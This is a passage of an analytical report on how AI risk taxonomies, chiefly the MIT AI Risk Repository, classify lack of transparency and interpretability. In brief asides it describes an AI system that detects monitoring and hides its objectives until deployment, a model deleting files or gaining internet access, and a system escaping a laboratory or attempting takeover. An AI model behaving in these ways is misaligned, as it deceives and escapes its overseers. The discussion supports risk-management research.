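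### A check that the company lacks

On the last view, opacity is like a sealed casing on a machine. The casing injures nobody, but it stops an inspector from seeing whether the brake is worn. IBM's taxonomy, the *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), comes close to this view. Its entry on lack of model transparency covers both poor documentation and a lack of insight into a model's inner workings. One concern it lists is that missing information may make it harder to evaluate risks or change the model.

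People who call opacity a source of risk or a hazard often do so because it can make other faults harder to find. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, list lack of explainability as a hazard because it can prevent developers from detecting shortcomings in the data or the model. Steimers and Schneider concede that explainability may not be a prime concern for functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with failures of control and protection systems. They still want developers to evaluate and document explainability, partly because doing so can help investigators after a failure.

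By this test, understanding the model would prevent only the harm from faults that the company would find by inspecting the network, would then deal with, and would not have found any other way. It would prevent no harm if the assistant had no faults, or if ordinary testing found the phrasing problem first. The value of understanding a model thus depends on how good the company's other checks are and on whether it acts on what it learns.

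The missing-safeguard view overlaps with the risk-source view. Under ISO 31000, an event can be a risk source, and it can also be something expected that does not happen. An inspection that should have found a fault but did not take place would therefore count as a risk source. The missing-safeguard view is still more useful to an engineer, because it specifies what the company should have been able to do.

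One objection is that a safeguard can hardly be missing if nobody has invented it. It would be strange to blame a carmaker in 1930 for not fitting airbags. ISO/IEC Guide 51 partly answers this objection. It defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and calls for a review of what is tolerable when advances in technology or knowledge make improvements economically feasible. A bank that uses an incomprehensible network where a short scoring rule would work equally well has failed to use an available safeguard. The developer of a general-purpose assistant mostly lacks such a safeguard because it exists only in part, and has to show that the remaining checks are good enough without it.

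ISO/IEC also rank the ways of reducing risk, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users, which must not replace the other two. Steimers and Schneider discuss interpretable models as part of inherently safe design. A separate monitor that blocks an opaque model's dangerous outputs would be a guard. A document telling customers that nobody fully understands the model would be information for users.

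The missing-safeguard view seems the best of the four for answering the board member's question, because it identifies which injuries are at stake and what would prevent them. It does not cover the loan applicant, whose complaint would remain even if the bank's checks were perfect and every decision were correct.

### What each label costs

These distinctions affect a company's risk register, the list of risks that it tracks and scores. One danger is counting opacity twice. *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022), a set of slides by the standard's editor, lists "transparency / explainability" among the things AI risks relate to and the lack of it among their causes. The published standard, as ANSI summarises it, treats transparency and explainability as an objective and their absence as a risk source. This causes no problem as long as the lists stay separate, just as a hospital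 can sensibly treat hygiene as an objective and poor hygiene as a source of infection.

Copying both lists into one register and adding up the scores can count the same harm twice. The assistant's register might list dangerous instructions, with one expected injury a year, and lack of explainability, scored by its consequences, with the same injury. The total would be two injuries a year, although the company expects only one. Repairing the flaw would also appear to prevent two injuries.

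Steimers and Schneider avoided a similar problem with safety. Other work often addressed safety directly, but they treated it as the result of a system being reliable and robust, which depends on other items in their list.

A register that lists only harms leads companies to neglect causes that several harms share. For example, a register might list eight harms, each with its own manager and budget. If interpretability research cost $5 million and prevented $1 million of damage from each harm, the company would avoid $8 million of damage in total. But no single manager would fund the research, because it would cost $5 million and prevent only $1 million of the damage they are responsible for, so each would probably buy another filter instead.

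Incident databases can have the same gap, because an incident report usually starts from an injury or a loss, and opacity is recorded only if someone investigates the cause. Some classification schemes include causes. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes one, built on the AI Incident Database, that covers an incident's technical causes as well as the system's goals and technologies.

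The other labels have drawbacks too. A company that treats opacity only as a wrong to people who deserve reasons may send out better explanation letters without answering the board member's question. If opacity is classified as a condition affecting every risk, it may not be scored, and nobody may be responsible for managing it. Calling it a missing safeguard could remove it from lists of risks, since a taxonomy that included one missing safeguard would have to justify leaving out others, such as missing audits, alarms and staff training.

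A register can avoid most of this by recording the parts of each risk in one entry. ISO notes that people usually express risk in terms of sources, potential events, consequences and likelihood. For the assistant, the source would be refusals that depend on phrasing, the event would be a dangerous answer, and the consequence would be an injury. The likelihood would be 20% for the flaw and 50% for its use, with a note that the evidence is weak and that nobody can inspect the network. The register would then show the opacity but count the injury only once. The loan applicant's missing reasons would get a separate entry because they are a different consequence.

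A database that combines entries from many documents can easily lose this structure. Golpayegani and colleagues describe Steimers and Schneider's scheme as a taxonomy of risk sources, and the MIT repository's domain taxonomy as focused on the consequences and impacts of risks. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces risk entries, has a page titled *Degree of Transparency and Explainability* that shows Steimers and Schneider's item filed as a risk in the MIT subdomain "Lack of transparency or interpretability". Something they described as a source is now classified among consequences, and a reader who saw only the category name would not know about the change.

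## How the MIT AI Risk Repository defines and counts the category

Slattery and colleagues built the repository by collecting risks from 74 documents that use "risk" to mean different things. Only 12 of the documents define the term explicitly. The team sorted nearly all of the risks into one list of domains, so what Steimers and Schneider call a source of risk is listed among consequences.

### From 17,288 articles to 1,725 risks

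The researchers registered their plan in April 2024 and searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, along with seven collections of preprints. They also followed up reference lists and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 articles. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from their decisions which articles are likely to be relevant and shows them those first. They stopped after 7,945 articles, when they seemed unlikely to find more relevant ones, and in the end accepted 43 documents. By December 2025, people had recommended another 122 documents, and the team had accepted 31 of them.

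To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and cover more than one sector. After registering the plan, the team added two exclusions that affect the coverage of opacity. The first removed documents about a single category of risk, so a paper like Burrell's, which classifies only the causes of opacity, would not qualify. The second removed documents that discuss sources of risk at a high level of abstraction. The team seems to have applied this rule narrowly, since Steimers and Schneider's paper, which lists sources of risk, was one of four key papers used to check the screening.

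Five researchers then copied each risk category and subcategory into a spreadsheet, with its description and page number, keeping the original wording where they could. This gave 1,725 entries. Many of the documents are preprints, and Slattery and colleagues found that 32 of the 74 do not describe their methods in any detail. A risk may therefore appear in the spreadsheet without good evidence for it.

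Some of the documents classify risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do. The researchers could not combine the two approaches satisfactorily, so they made two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records which entity causes a risk (a human, an AI system or something else), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains.

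Slattery and colleagues developed both taxonomies by "best fit" synthesis, a literature review method that starts from an existing classification. Researchers sort the extracted risks into it, look for common themes among those that do not fit, and change the categories to include them. They repeat this until the categories work for all the relevant risks. The method is faster than building a classification from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point acts as a "lens" on everything that follows. Of the 1,725 entries, they could place 1,506 in the Domain Taxonomy and 1,480 in the Causal Taxonomy. The rest mostly gave too little information or did not describe a risk.

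### How opacity got a place

For the Domain Taxonomy, the team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The 2022 taxonomy has six areas: discrimination and hate speech, leaks of information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. None of its 20 subcategories covers opacity, which is understandable because nearly all of them describe effects on people, society or the environment.

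One researcher tried to sort 100 extracted risks into these areas. Most of the risks that did not fit concerned the safety, failures, limitations or security of AI systems themselves. The team therefore added a seventh area, "AI system capability & safety", which listed "Lack of transparency/interpretability" as 7.3. The area also included AI systems pursuing their own goals, lack of robustness, AI sentience and autonomous weapons.

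After sorting another 100 risks, the researchers renamed the area and removed autonomous weapons as a separate category. They then sorted the remaining 577 and split the category on AI pursuing its own goals, because it mixed how a system behaves with what it can do. Dangerous capabilities became 7.2, which moved opacity to 7.4, under its present name of "Lack of transparency or interpretability". The researchers later added multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with each other, as 7.6.

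The researchers added opacity to the taxonomy because a number of entries did not fit any other category. They did not first have to decide whether it was a harm, a source of harm or a missing safeguard. In one place they describe the Domain Taxonomy as classifying risks "by their effects", and in another as covering "hazards and harms". The second description suits subdomain 7.4 better, but it doesn't specify whether opacity is a hazard or a harm.

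The starting point probably also affected how finely they divided the subject. Weidinger and colleagues had four subcategories for malicious use, and the repository still has three. A team that started from a taxonomy with a whole section on opacity might have created separate subdomains for secrecy and complexity.

The repository's category numbers are not stable, so citations should include the category's name and the repository version. On the repository's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, fraud is 4.2 and cyberattacks are 4.3, but the published paper swaps these numbers.

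### The definition clause by clause

The definition begins with a condition, "challenges in understanding or explaining the decision-making processes of AI systems". It then lists the condition's possible effects, which are mistrust, difficulty in enforcing standards or holding people accountable for harm, and "the inability to identify and correct errors".

The phrase "understanding or explaining" covers both interpretability and explainability, and the definition does not specify who has to do either, so the secret lending rule and the published neural network both qualify. However, "decision-making processes" is narrower than the "transparency" in the category's name. A company that refuses to disclose how much electricity its model uses is not being transparent, but its refusal does not make the model's decisions harder to understand.

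In their longer note on the subdomain, Slattery and colleagues explain that users who cannot find out how a system produced an output may lack confidence in the system and resist adopting it. It is strange to count this mistrust as a harm without qualification, because it causes a loss only if the system is good. If the assistant from the earlier example does recognise dangerous requests only by their phrasing, a customer who mistrusts it and refuses to buy it has made the right decision. Trusting a system too much belongs to a different subdomain (5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use").

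The clause on standards and accountability is more convincing. According to the note, auditors with incomplete information may struggle to reproduce a system or check it for accuracy and bias. If nobody can assess whether a system complies with the rules, this may create a "responsibility gap", in which no one can be held to account. The researchers consider this especially pressing in healthcare and the military, where a wrong decision can kill people.

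The last clause, on errors, is the closest to the board member's question. Engineers will not fix the assistant's refusals if they do not know that those refusals depend on phrasing. But "inability" is too strong, since developers find many errors by testing and correct them by retraining, without understanding the network. The longer note discusses this mainly as a problem for users, who may misinterpret results or struggle to correct them. It cites two documents for this problem and six for users' lack of trust.

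The note has a good deal on users and regulators but very little on the developer who must decide whether to release a model. Its remarks on auditing could apply to a check before release, but it does not discuss a model that passes every test for the wrong reasons. The note on subdomain 7.1, about AI pursuing its own goals, comes closest. It describes a system that recognises when people are monitoring it and hides its objectives until it is deployed.

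This gap matters if developers follow the researchers' advice and use the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. For 7.4, a company could give users clear explanations and auditors a well-organised file, then consider the item finished without ever asking why its assistant refuses dangerous requests.

The gap may come from the documents rather than from a decision by the researchers. They wrote the definitions in the last round of revision and based the longer notes on the entries they sorted into each subdomain. The note on 7.4 therefore mostly summarizes earlier authors' concerns, which were often about systems that make decisions about people, such as medical or public-sector systems.

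### What 3% and 30% measure

Subdomain 7.4 accounts for 3% of the risks in the repository and appears in 30% of the documents. In the first version, which had 777 risks from 43 documents, the figures were 3% and 27%.

Three percent sounds small, but there are 24 subdomains, so the average share is only

100% ÷ 24 ≈ 4.2%

The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, so the average subdomain appears in about 33% of documents. Opacity is therefore slightly below average on both measures. It appears much more often than multi-agent risks (7% of documents) or AI welfare (3%).

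A category's share of the listed risks is a poor measure of how much authors care about it, because the share depends on how finely they divide the other risks. Suppose one document lists lack of explainability and 12 kinds of cyberattack, and another lists lack of explainability and "cyberattacks". Lack of explainability makes up 8% of the first list and 50% of the second, although the authors may be equally worried about it.

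The share of documents avoids this problem, but it counts related documents separately. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the taxonomies in the collection, in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The three overlap heavily, and none has an entry that the researchers placed in 7.4, so one group's choice of subject lowers opacity's share three times.

Both figures also miss opacity when it is part of some other risk. Slattery and colleagues note that risks can span several domains, but they filed each one only under the subdomain that seemed most relevant. An entry about opaque models that hide misaligned goals could go under 7.1 or 7.4, and would add to the opacity count only under 7.4. Subdomain 6.5, "Governance failure", also overlaps with opacity. Its note lists opaque decision-making as one reason why it is hard to establish who is responsible for a failure, and describes how much more technology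 companies know about their systems than regulators do. The 3% is therefore best read as the share of entries mainly about opacity, and the share that mention it must be higher, possibly much higher.

### How an AI system can "cause" its own opacity

Slattery and colleagues also report percentages for 7.4 under the Causal Taxonomy. These are consistent with totals of 19 entries in the first version and 41 in the current one. The numbers in brackets below are calculated from those totals.

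| Code for entries in 7.4 | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 79% (15) | 51% (21) |
| Caused by humans | 5% (1) | 20% (8) |
| Other or ambiguous cause | 16% (3) | 29% (12) |
| Intentional | None | None |
| Unintentional | 58% (11) | 56% (23) |
| Intent not clearly specified | 42% (8) | 44% (18) |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's page defines a risk caused by AI as one due to "a decision or action made by an AI system". Taken literally, this definition makes little sense for opacity, because a neural network does not become hard to understand by deciding or doing anything.

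The history of the code suggests that the researchers meant it to record who or what acts. They started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous. Their first adaptation had a variable called "cause", which recorded whether a risk came from inside or outside the system. Opacity due to complexity would have fitted well as a risk from inside. But the coders found "cause" too broad and noticed that they were mostly recording the main actor in each description, so they renamed the variable "actor". An expert reviewer objected that this confused agents with tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The researchers then renamed it "entity", though the definition still requires a decision or an action.

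In practice, "caused by AI" probably means that the original description is mainly about the AI system. The codes for environmental harm support this reading. The researchers coded 46% of those entries as caused by AI, although AI models don't decide how much electricity or water their data centres use.

The code can then depend on how an author happened to phrase a sentence. Here are three descriptions of the same assistant:

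- The assistant's decisions are difficult to explain.
- The company chose a design that its engineers could not explain.
- Large neural networks are too complex for people to follow.

A coder following the rule to take risks as presented would probably choose AI for the first, human for the second and perhaps "other" for the third. All three are true, and the assistant would be equally dangerous under each.

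The code could also refer to the harm rather than the opacity. If an opaque system wrongly refuses someone a loan, a decision by an AI system has caused harm. But a system with a short, public scoring rule could make the same wrong decision, so the code would provide no information about opacity.

The codes for intent are also hard to take literally. The repository defines an unintentional risk as an "unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". Developers who train a large network expect not to understand it, so this definition would make its opacity intentional. The coders presumably used the ordinary meaning of "unintentional", which includes side effects that someone foresees but does not want. They similarly coded 67% of entries on environmental harm as unintentional, even though the electricity use of data centres is foreseeable.

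No entry is coded as intentional, which is more surprising because some opacity is deliberate, as when a lender hides a scoring rule from competitors. The longer note on 7.4 mentions that companies may be reluctant to share algorithms, data and methods they consider proprietary. Of the eight entries coded as caused by humans, three are coded as unintentional and five as not clearly specifying intent. Perhaps the original documents mentioned secrecy without discussing anyone's motives, in which case the coders were right not to guess. Still, filtering the database for intentional risks would return nothing about deliberate secrecy from this subdomain.

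Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the causal codes to choose remedies, with training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for those that come from AI. This would work badly for opacity. The secretive lender's opacity comes from a human decision, but the remedy is an order to disclose the rule rather than training. A technical standard requiring faithful explanations from large neural networks would be more relevant, but developers mostly do not know how to meet one.

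### One coder per risk

The share of opacity entries coded as caused by AI fell from 79% to 51% between the two versions. If the original 19 entries kept their codes, only six of the 22 new entries were coded as caused by AI, seven as caused by humans, and nine as having another or an ambiguous cause. Newer documents may more often describe opacity as a result of people's choices, or the coders may have changed how they applied the categories.

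The published figures are not enough to settle this, because a single reviewer coded each risk and consulted the team only where relevant. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract and code every risk would have reduced error and bias. They also have not tested whether people outside the team would categorize the risks the same way.

With only 41 entries, small coding disagreements would matter a good deal. If a second coder moved five entries from "AI" to "other", the share caused by AI would fall from 51% to 39%, and "other" would become the largest group at 41%. One change would also overturn the finding that nobody coded an entry as intentional. The finding that opacity is a fairly common entry is less sensitive to coding errors, because it would take many more of them to make opacity as rare as AI welfare or as common as discrimination.

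The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, now also has databases of AI incidents and of laws and policies that people can search by risk domain, so the coding affects what they find there. A regulator looking for laws on opacity could miss one about companies' secrecy if it was filed under governance failure.

The repository does not record the likelihood or severity of risks, or the interactions between them. The last omission is a particular problem for opacity. In the assistant's case, the database could have one entry for unreliable refusals and another for lack of interpretability, but no link showing that the lack of interpretability is why the company failed to fix the refusals.

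*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), a newer study by members of the same group, supplies some of the missing estimates. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on measures including the probability and severity of harm. The five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

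Opacity is not among the five, but this is weak evidence that the experts thought it unimportant. An expert who believed that opacity makes dangerous capabilities much harder to detect could reasonably have scored dangerous capabilities higher and rated opacity only on the harm it causes by itself.

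## What it means for the risk to arise before deployment

The Causal Taxonomy records whether a risk arises before or after deployment, as well as who causes it and whether anyone intends it. Slattery and colleagues coded only 15% of the entries in subdomain 7.4 as pre-deployment and 51% as post-deployment, even though neural networks become hard to understand during training, which comes before release. This is probably because "arises" is ambiguous. It could refer to when a system becomes opaque, when its opacity contributes to harm, or when someone could find the problem and act on it. For a single system, these times can be months or years apart.

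### Eight ways to become dangerous

The timing codes go back to Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which classifies how AI systems become dangerous. Its table combines two stages with four kinds of cause, giving eight pathways. The MIT team cites the version published in 2016.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A saboteur alters the software | Designers give the system the wrong goals | People obtain a complete system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A system improves itself and starts to pursue its own goals |
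| After deployment | Hackers take the system over | A user gives a badly thought-out command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A system that has passed every test for years tries to take over |

Yampolskiy uses "timing" to mean the stage at which a system "can acquire its undesirable properties". A saboteur's change to the code before release is therefore a pre-deployment risk, even if it does no damage until years later. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), which uses a simplified version of the table, also sorts risks by the stage at which they form.

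Yampolskiy doesn't always follow this definition. He lists undetected bugs and design mistakes under mistakes after deployment, but by his definition they belong before deployment, because the system already had them at release. He seems to have classified them by when they cause trouble rather than when they arise. He acknowledges that most of the problems would fit several categories, and says he put each one where it was most likely to occur.

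He also puts opacity among mistakes after deployment, writing that as a deployed system "continues to evolve", it may become unpredictable, too complex and non-transparent. The assistant in the earlier example doesn't change in this way if the company leaves its weights alone after release, so they stay as hard to read as they were before.

### What the MIT team changed

Slattery and colleagues kept the two stages, but their timing variable records when a document presents the risk as *occurring*, which can be long after the property behind the risk appeared. They count vulnerabilities due to coding errors as pre-deployment, although a vulnerability harms nobody until someone exploits it. But they count misuse as post-deployment because that is when people misuse the model, even if the model could have been misused before its release.

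Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so they took it to mean that end users, and not only developers, are using the product.

An early version of the variable had four codes, for risks that occur before deployment, after it, at both stages, or at an unclear time. The researchers later merged "both" and "unclear" into "other", because most clearly specified risks fitted one of the two main stages. The merger is a particular problem for opacity. An author who explains that opacity hampers engineers before release and customers after it would get the same code as one who never mentions timing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page makes this harder to notice, because it describes "other" only as lacking a clearly specified time.

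### One assistant, three dates

Suppose the company finishes training the assistant in March and releases it in June. In September, someone words a request in an unusual way, gets instructions for making a toxic gas, and injures several people.

| Question | Answer | Timing code |
|---|---|---|
| When did the network become opaque? | During training, by March | Pre-deployment |
| When did its opacity contribute to harm? | In September, because nobody had found the flaw | Post-deployment |
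| When could engineers have looked for the flaw and acted? | At any time from March onwards | Other |

The board member mostly cares about when engineers can act, and the repository has no code for that. The earlier invented numbers show why it matters. With a 20% chance that the flaw exists, the company expected one injury a year. If engineers can find the flaw and repair it before June, the expected number is zero. If they find and repair it three months after release, the company should expect

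1 × 3/12 = 0.25 injuries

in the meantime. If only 1% of customers have access during those months, and injuries are proportional to the number of users, this falls to 0.0025. The network becomes opaque in March in all of these cases, so a code based on that date could not distinguish them.

When to act also depends on who needs to understand the system. *Artificial Intelligence Fairness in the Context of Accessibility Research on Intelligent Systems* (2019), which concerns technology for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, distinguishes the need to decide whether a complex system that makes somewhat unpredictable errors is ready to deploy from end users' later need to decide whether to trust a particular output. An explanation shown next to each output could help users but come too late to inform the decision to deploy.

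*AI Risk Profiles*, by Sherman and Eisenberg of the company Credo AI, proposes a standard for disclosing a system's risks before deployment. Slattery and colleagues included this document in the repository but gave none of its risks a pre-deployment code. This is consistent, since developers can disclose a risk before deployment that they expect to cause harm afterward. But anyone who filtered the database for pre-deployment risks would miss the document, even though it was written for that stage.

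Different causes of opacity have different dates as well.

| Case | When the system becomes opaque | When harm is likely | When people can best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large network that nobody understands | Before release | Mostly after release | Before and after |
| A simple lending rule that the lender keeps secret | When applicants first need to know the rule | After release | At any time, by disclosing it |
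| A model whose makers kept no records of its training data | Before release | Mostly after release | Before release, while people still remember |
| A model that goes on learning while people use it | Partly after release | After release | Before and after |

Opacity in large neural networks is a pre-deployment risk in the sense that it already exists before release, or that engineers should deal with it then. Any harm to the public usually comes after release.

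### What the percentages measure

The published figures cover the database as of its fourth version, released in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The entry counts in brackets are calculated from the total of 41 in subdomain 7.4.

| | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risks | 13% | 62% | 25% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability (7.4) | 15% (6) | 51% (21) | 34% (14) |
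| Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) | 18% | 33% | 48% |
| Governance failure (6.5) | 40% | 28% | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (4.3) | None | 94% | 6% |

Opacity is slightly more likely than the average risk to be coded as pre-deployment, but the difference means very little. At the average rate of 13%, about five of the 41 opacity entries would be pre-deployment, and six are. Each risk had only one coder, so a single different decision could remove the difference. The other two codes differ more from the average: 21 opacity entries are post-deployment and 14 are "other", compared with about 25 and ten at the average rates. Authors seem to connect opacity with a particular stage a little less often than they do most risks.

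Fraud is easier to classify by timing because a fraudster needs a working system and a victim, so both the harm and the act that causes it come after release. Lack of robustness is more like opacity, since a model can acquire a weakness in training and fail because of it in use.

The coders seem often to have dated a risk by when its harm occurs rather than when its source arises. Steimers and Schneider list sources of risk, yet their list has no pre-deployment codes in Slattery and colleagues' table for each document. A low degree of explainability, one of the items, is present in a model before deployment, so at least that item should have been coded as pre-deployment if the coders had dated risks by their source. The rule to code risks as authors present them may explain this, because an author can describe a fault solely by its effect on users, even if developers introduced it.

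This makes some of the advice built on the codes less useful. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations concerned with safety during development could look particularly at the 13% of risks coded pre-deployment. For opacity, that would give them six entries. Including those coded "other" would bring the total to 20 but still miss the 21 coded post-deployment, some of which probably describe networks that became opaque in training. A developer reviewing a model before release should read all 41, which would take less than an afternoon.

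Slattery and colleagues also warn that excessive attention to post-deployment risks may lead people to overlook threats from development. The concern is reasonable, but the 62% is weak evidence for it. Much of that share could come from authors who worry about development mistakes but describe them by their effects on customers.

### How the original documents date opacity

The published tables give timing codes for 7.4 only as totals, but they show which documents have entries in 7.4 and which have pre-deployment codes. Several have both, and four of these show what a pre-deployment entry on opacity might describe.

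Schnitzer and colleagues give the most detail because they label every hazard with the stages at which it matters. Their stages are scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and finally monitoring and maintenance. Four of their 24 hazards concern opacity.

| Hazard | Stages | Natural timing code |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of explainability | Modelling | Pre-deployment |
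| Lack of data understanding | Data preparation, modelling | Pre-deployment |
| Insufficient development documentation | Scoping, data preparation, modelling | Pre-deployment |
| Inappropriate transparency to end users | Scoping, evaluation and deployment, monitoring | Other |

A pre-deployment code fits lack of explainability well in Schnitzer and colleagues' scheme, because developers should look before release for the shortcomings it hides. The network also becomes opaque before release, so only the harm comes later. However, they title this part of their scheme "When to address AI hazards" but explain it in terms of the phases in which hazards emerge. The two stages are often the same, as with biased training data, but they can differ for data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives. Schnitzer and colleagues assign drift to the monitoring stage, but recommend that developers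 prepare for foreseeable changes during development.

The stages also don't match the MIT codes, because evaluation and deployment form one stage and the MIT boundary between pre-deployment and post-deployment falls within it.

They illustrate their method with a neural network for detecting a type of electrical fault in power grids that can start wildfires. The network only alerts a person, who decides what to do. They simulated using the method in four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. Since acting on an alert could mean shutting down the grid, they judged that users needed more transparency, and proposed a dashboard that shows the input data behind each alert. Developers would plan the dashboard before deployment and operators would use it afterwards, so "other" is the right code for this hazard. The dashboard would show an operator the voltage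 and current readings but not how the network had processed them, so it improves transparency for users without removing the problem that developers face in modelling.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a discussion paper and not a statement of policy, is mainly about what people can find out and when. It reports that even the builders of frontier systems cannot fully explain their inner workings or predict with certainty what comes next. It lists a lack of interpretability among the barriers to monitoring progress, separately from a lack of transparency about training data. It also says that the limited interpretability of large neural networks can make safety hard to assure, and that the more general a system is, the harder it is to evaluate for every possible use before deployment. A pre-deployment code fits these passages better if it refers to when a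 system should be checked than if it refers to when harm occurs, because the dangers that the checks should catch mostly come later.

The UK government paper mentions one harm that comes before deployment, which is that poor interpretability has probably slowed the adoption of AI in some sectors. If a hospital doesn't buy a good diagnostic system because nobody can explain it, the hospital loses the benefits of deploying it. If the system is bad, the hospital is better off without it.

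NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI includes a risk about the value chain, probably the one that belongs in 7.4. It covers poor vetting of suppliers and the use of other companies' components, including data, that developers can't trace to their source. These problems mostly arise before release, which is also the best time to fix them, so a pre-deployment code fits. But this risk is about transparency between companies, and a developer with a complete record of every supplier would still be unable to answer the board member's question.

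The oldest of the four is a 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. "Pre-deployment" could also mislead here, because nobody had built such a system in 2018. A coder who went by the calendar would have given every risk in the review a pre-deployment code. The MIT team evidently considered when each risk would arise in the life of the imagined system, because this document has pre-deployment, post-deployment and "other" codes.

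### Missing records and governance failure

Governance failure is the only subdomain in which pre-deployment is the most common code. Its definition concerns inadequate regulation and oversight, which can matter at any stage. Pre-deployment may be common here partly because some entries describe things people failed to do during development, such as keeping records.

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* has an entry of this kind on lack of training data transparency. Without documentation of how developers collected, curated and used a model's data, the model's behaviour can be harder to explain. The MIT team appears to have classified this entry under governance failure, although its description seems to fit 7.4. Part of the problem, as in the neighbouring entry *Lack of model transparency*, is missing documentation from when the model was built.

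There is a decent argument for treating missing records as a governance problem, because a rule requiring records would largely solve it, while no such rule would make a large network understandable. But classifying missing records separately from networks that are hard to understand affects the timing figures. Missing records are about the clearest example of opacity that arises before deployment, since only the developers could have kept them. If one such entry moved from governance failure to 7.4, the pre-deployment share of 7.4 entries would rise from 6 of 41 to 7 of 42, or 17%. If four moved, it would be 10 of 45, or 22%, the same as for robustness.

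The 15% therefore depends partly on where the researchers set the boundary between two subdomains. A search for literature on opacity before release needs to cover both.

### Staff use, updates and a research model

The MIT definition of deployment works well for a product that a company finishes, releases and then leaves unchanged. It works less well for the way companies now develop AI.

Staff often use a model before customers do. Suppose an accountant at the developer uses the model to check invoices, and it deletes them. The MIT definition leaves it unclear whether this harm came before or after deployment, because she is an end user in the ordinary sense but works for the developer. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by counting internal use as deployment. Their approach seems better for safety, because a model with access to a company's files can do damage whether or not it has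 paying customers. If internal use did not count as deployment, a company could give a model to thousands of employees and still describe every resulting problem as pre-deployment.

Staff use also gives a company more time to find problems before the public is exposed to them, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. However, the staff there were already using the system when the problem was found.

Updates also make a risk harder to date. If the company retrains the assistant in October and releases the new version in November, the new weights become opaque after the product is deployed but before the new version is. The simplest solution is to date everything by version, so that October counts as pre-deployment again and the engineers repeat their checks. Slattery and colleagues do not specify whether a coder should date a risk by product or by version.

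Dating a risk by version stops working if a system keeps changing its own weights in use, because there is no new release that anyone could inspect beforehand. Yampolskiy called the difference between the stages "very blurry" for self-improving AI and suggested dividing such a system's life at the point where it reaches human-level intelligence or beyond. That division might suit forecasting, but it would be hard to use in an audit because people would have to agree on when the system had reached that point. The UK government paper also predicted that future frontier systems would need some ability to improve themselves after deployment.

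A model can also cause harm before it is released. Suppose a company is testing a research model that gains access to the internet, and the company pauses training until it has fixed the security gap. Under the MIT definition, this is pre-deployment because end users are not using the model. The model could still affect people outside the company, so the possible harm and the company's response are both pre-deployment too. Opacity may not have caused this failure of containment, but it would make it harder for the engineers to predict what the model might do with the access.

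Yampolskiy's paper includes a similar hypothetical case, in which researchers keep an unsafe system in a secure laboratory and never intend to deploy it, but hackers or activists help it escape. He classifies this as a danger after deployment, although nobody has deployed the system and it was unsafe from the start. The escape put the system in contact with the outside world, and such contact is a better guide to when people are in danger than the release date. If a research model could reach the internet, a safety review scheduled for just before release could come after the first harm.

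## How other frameworks define the entry, and why many have none

The 41 entries in subdomain 7.4 come from only 22 of the MIT repository's 74 documents, and five of those documents supply nearly half the entries. In PromptRiskDB's copy of the database, IBM's atlas has six entries and China's national framework has one, mostly because IBM split the subject into small parts while the Chinese committee covered it in a single paragraph. The other 52 documents have no entry in 7.4, often because of how they sort risks.

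### IBM's many small entries

IBM wrote *AI Risk Atlas* for companies that are considering deploying AI. A company reads the entries, decides which ones apply to its plans, and can record why it excluded the others. The March 2025 edition has eight entries about opacity.

| Entry | What is missing | IBM's category |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplainable output | A precise explanation of an output | Output |
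| Inaccessible training data | Access to the data, without which explanations are more likely to be wrong | Output |
| Untraceable attribution | Access to the training content behind an output | Output |
| Unreliable source attribution | A correct account of which training data led to an output | Output |
| Lack of training data transparency | Records of how people collected, curated and used the data | Training data |
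| Lack of data transparency | Details of the datasets used for training or tuning | Non-technical |
| Lack of model transparency | Documentation of the model, and insight into its inner workings | Non-technical |
| Lack of system transparency | Documentation of the system around the model | Non-technical |

IBM groups risks by where they originate, but it applies this rule loosely. At least four of the eight entries concern training data, and they appear in three categories, so a data manager who read only the training-data risks would find just one of them. IBM also attributes unexplainable outputs to complex deep-learning architectures, but classifies them as output risks.

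Dividing the problem this finely is still useful because different people can fix different parts of it. A development team could write a model's missing documentation in a few weeks, whereas nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works. IBM puts both problems in one entry, "Lack of model transparency", so a company might mark it as resolved once the documentation is finished.

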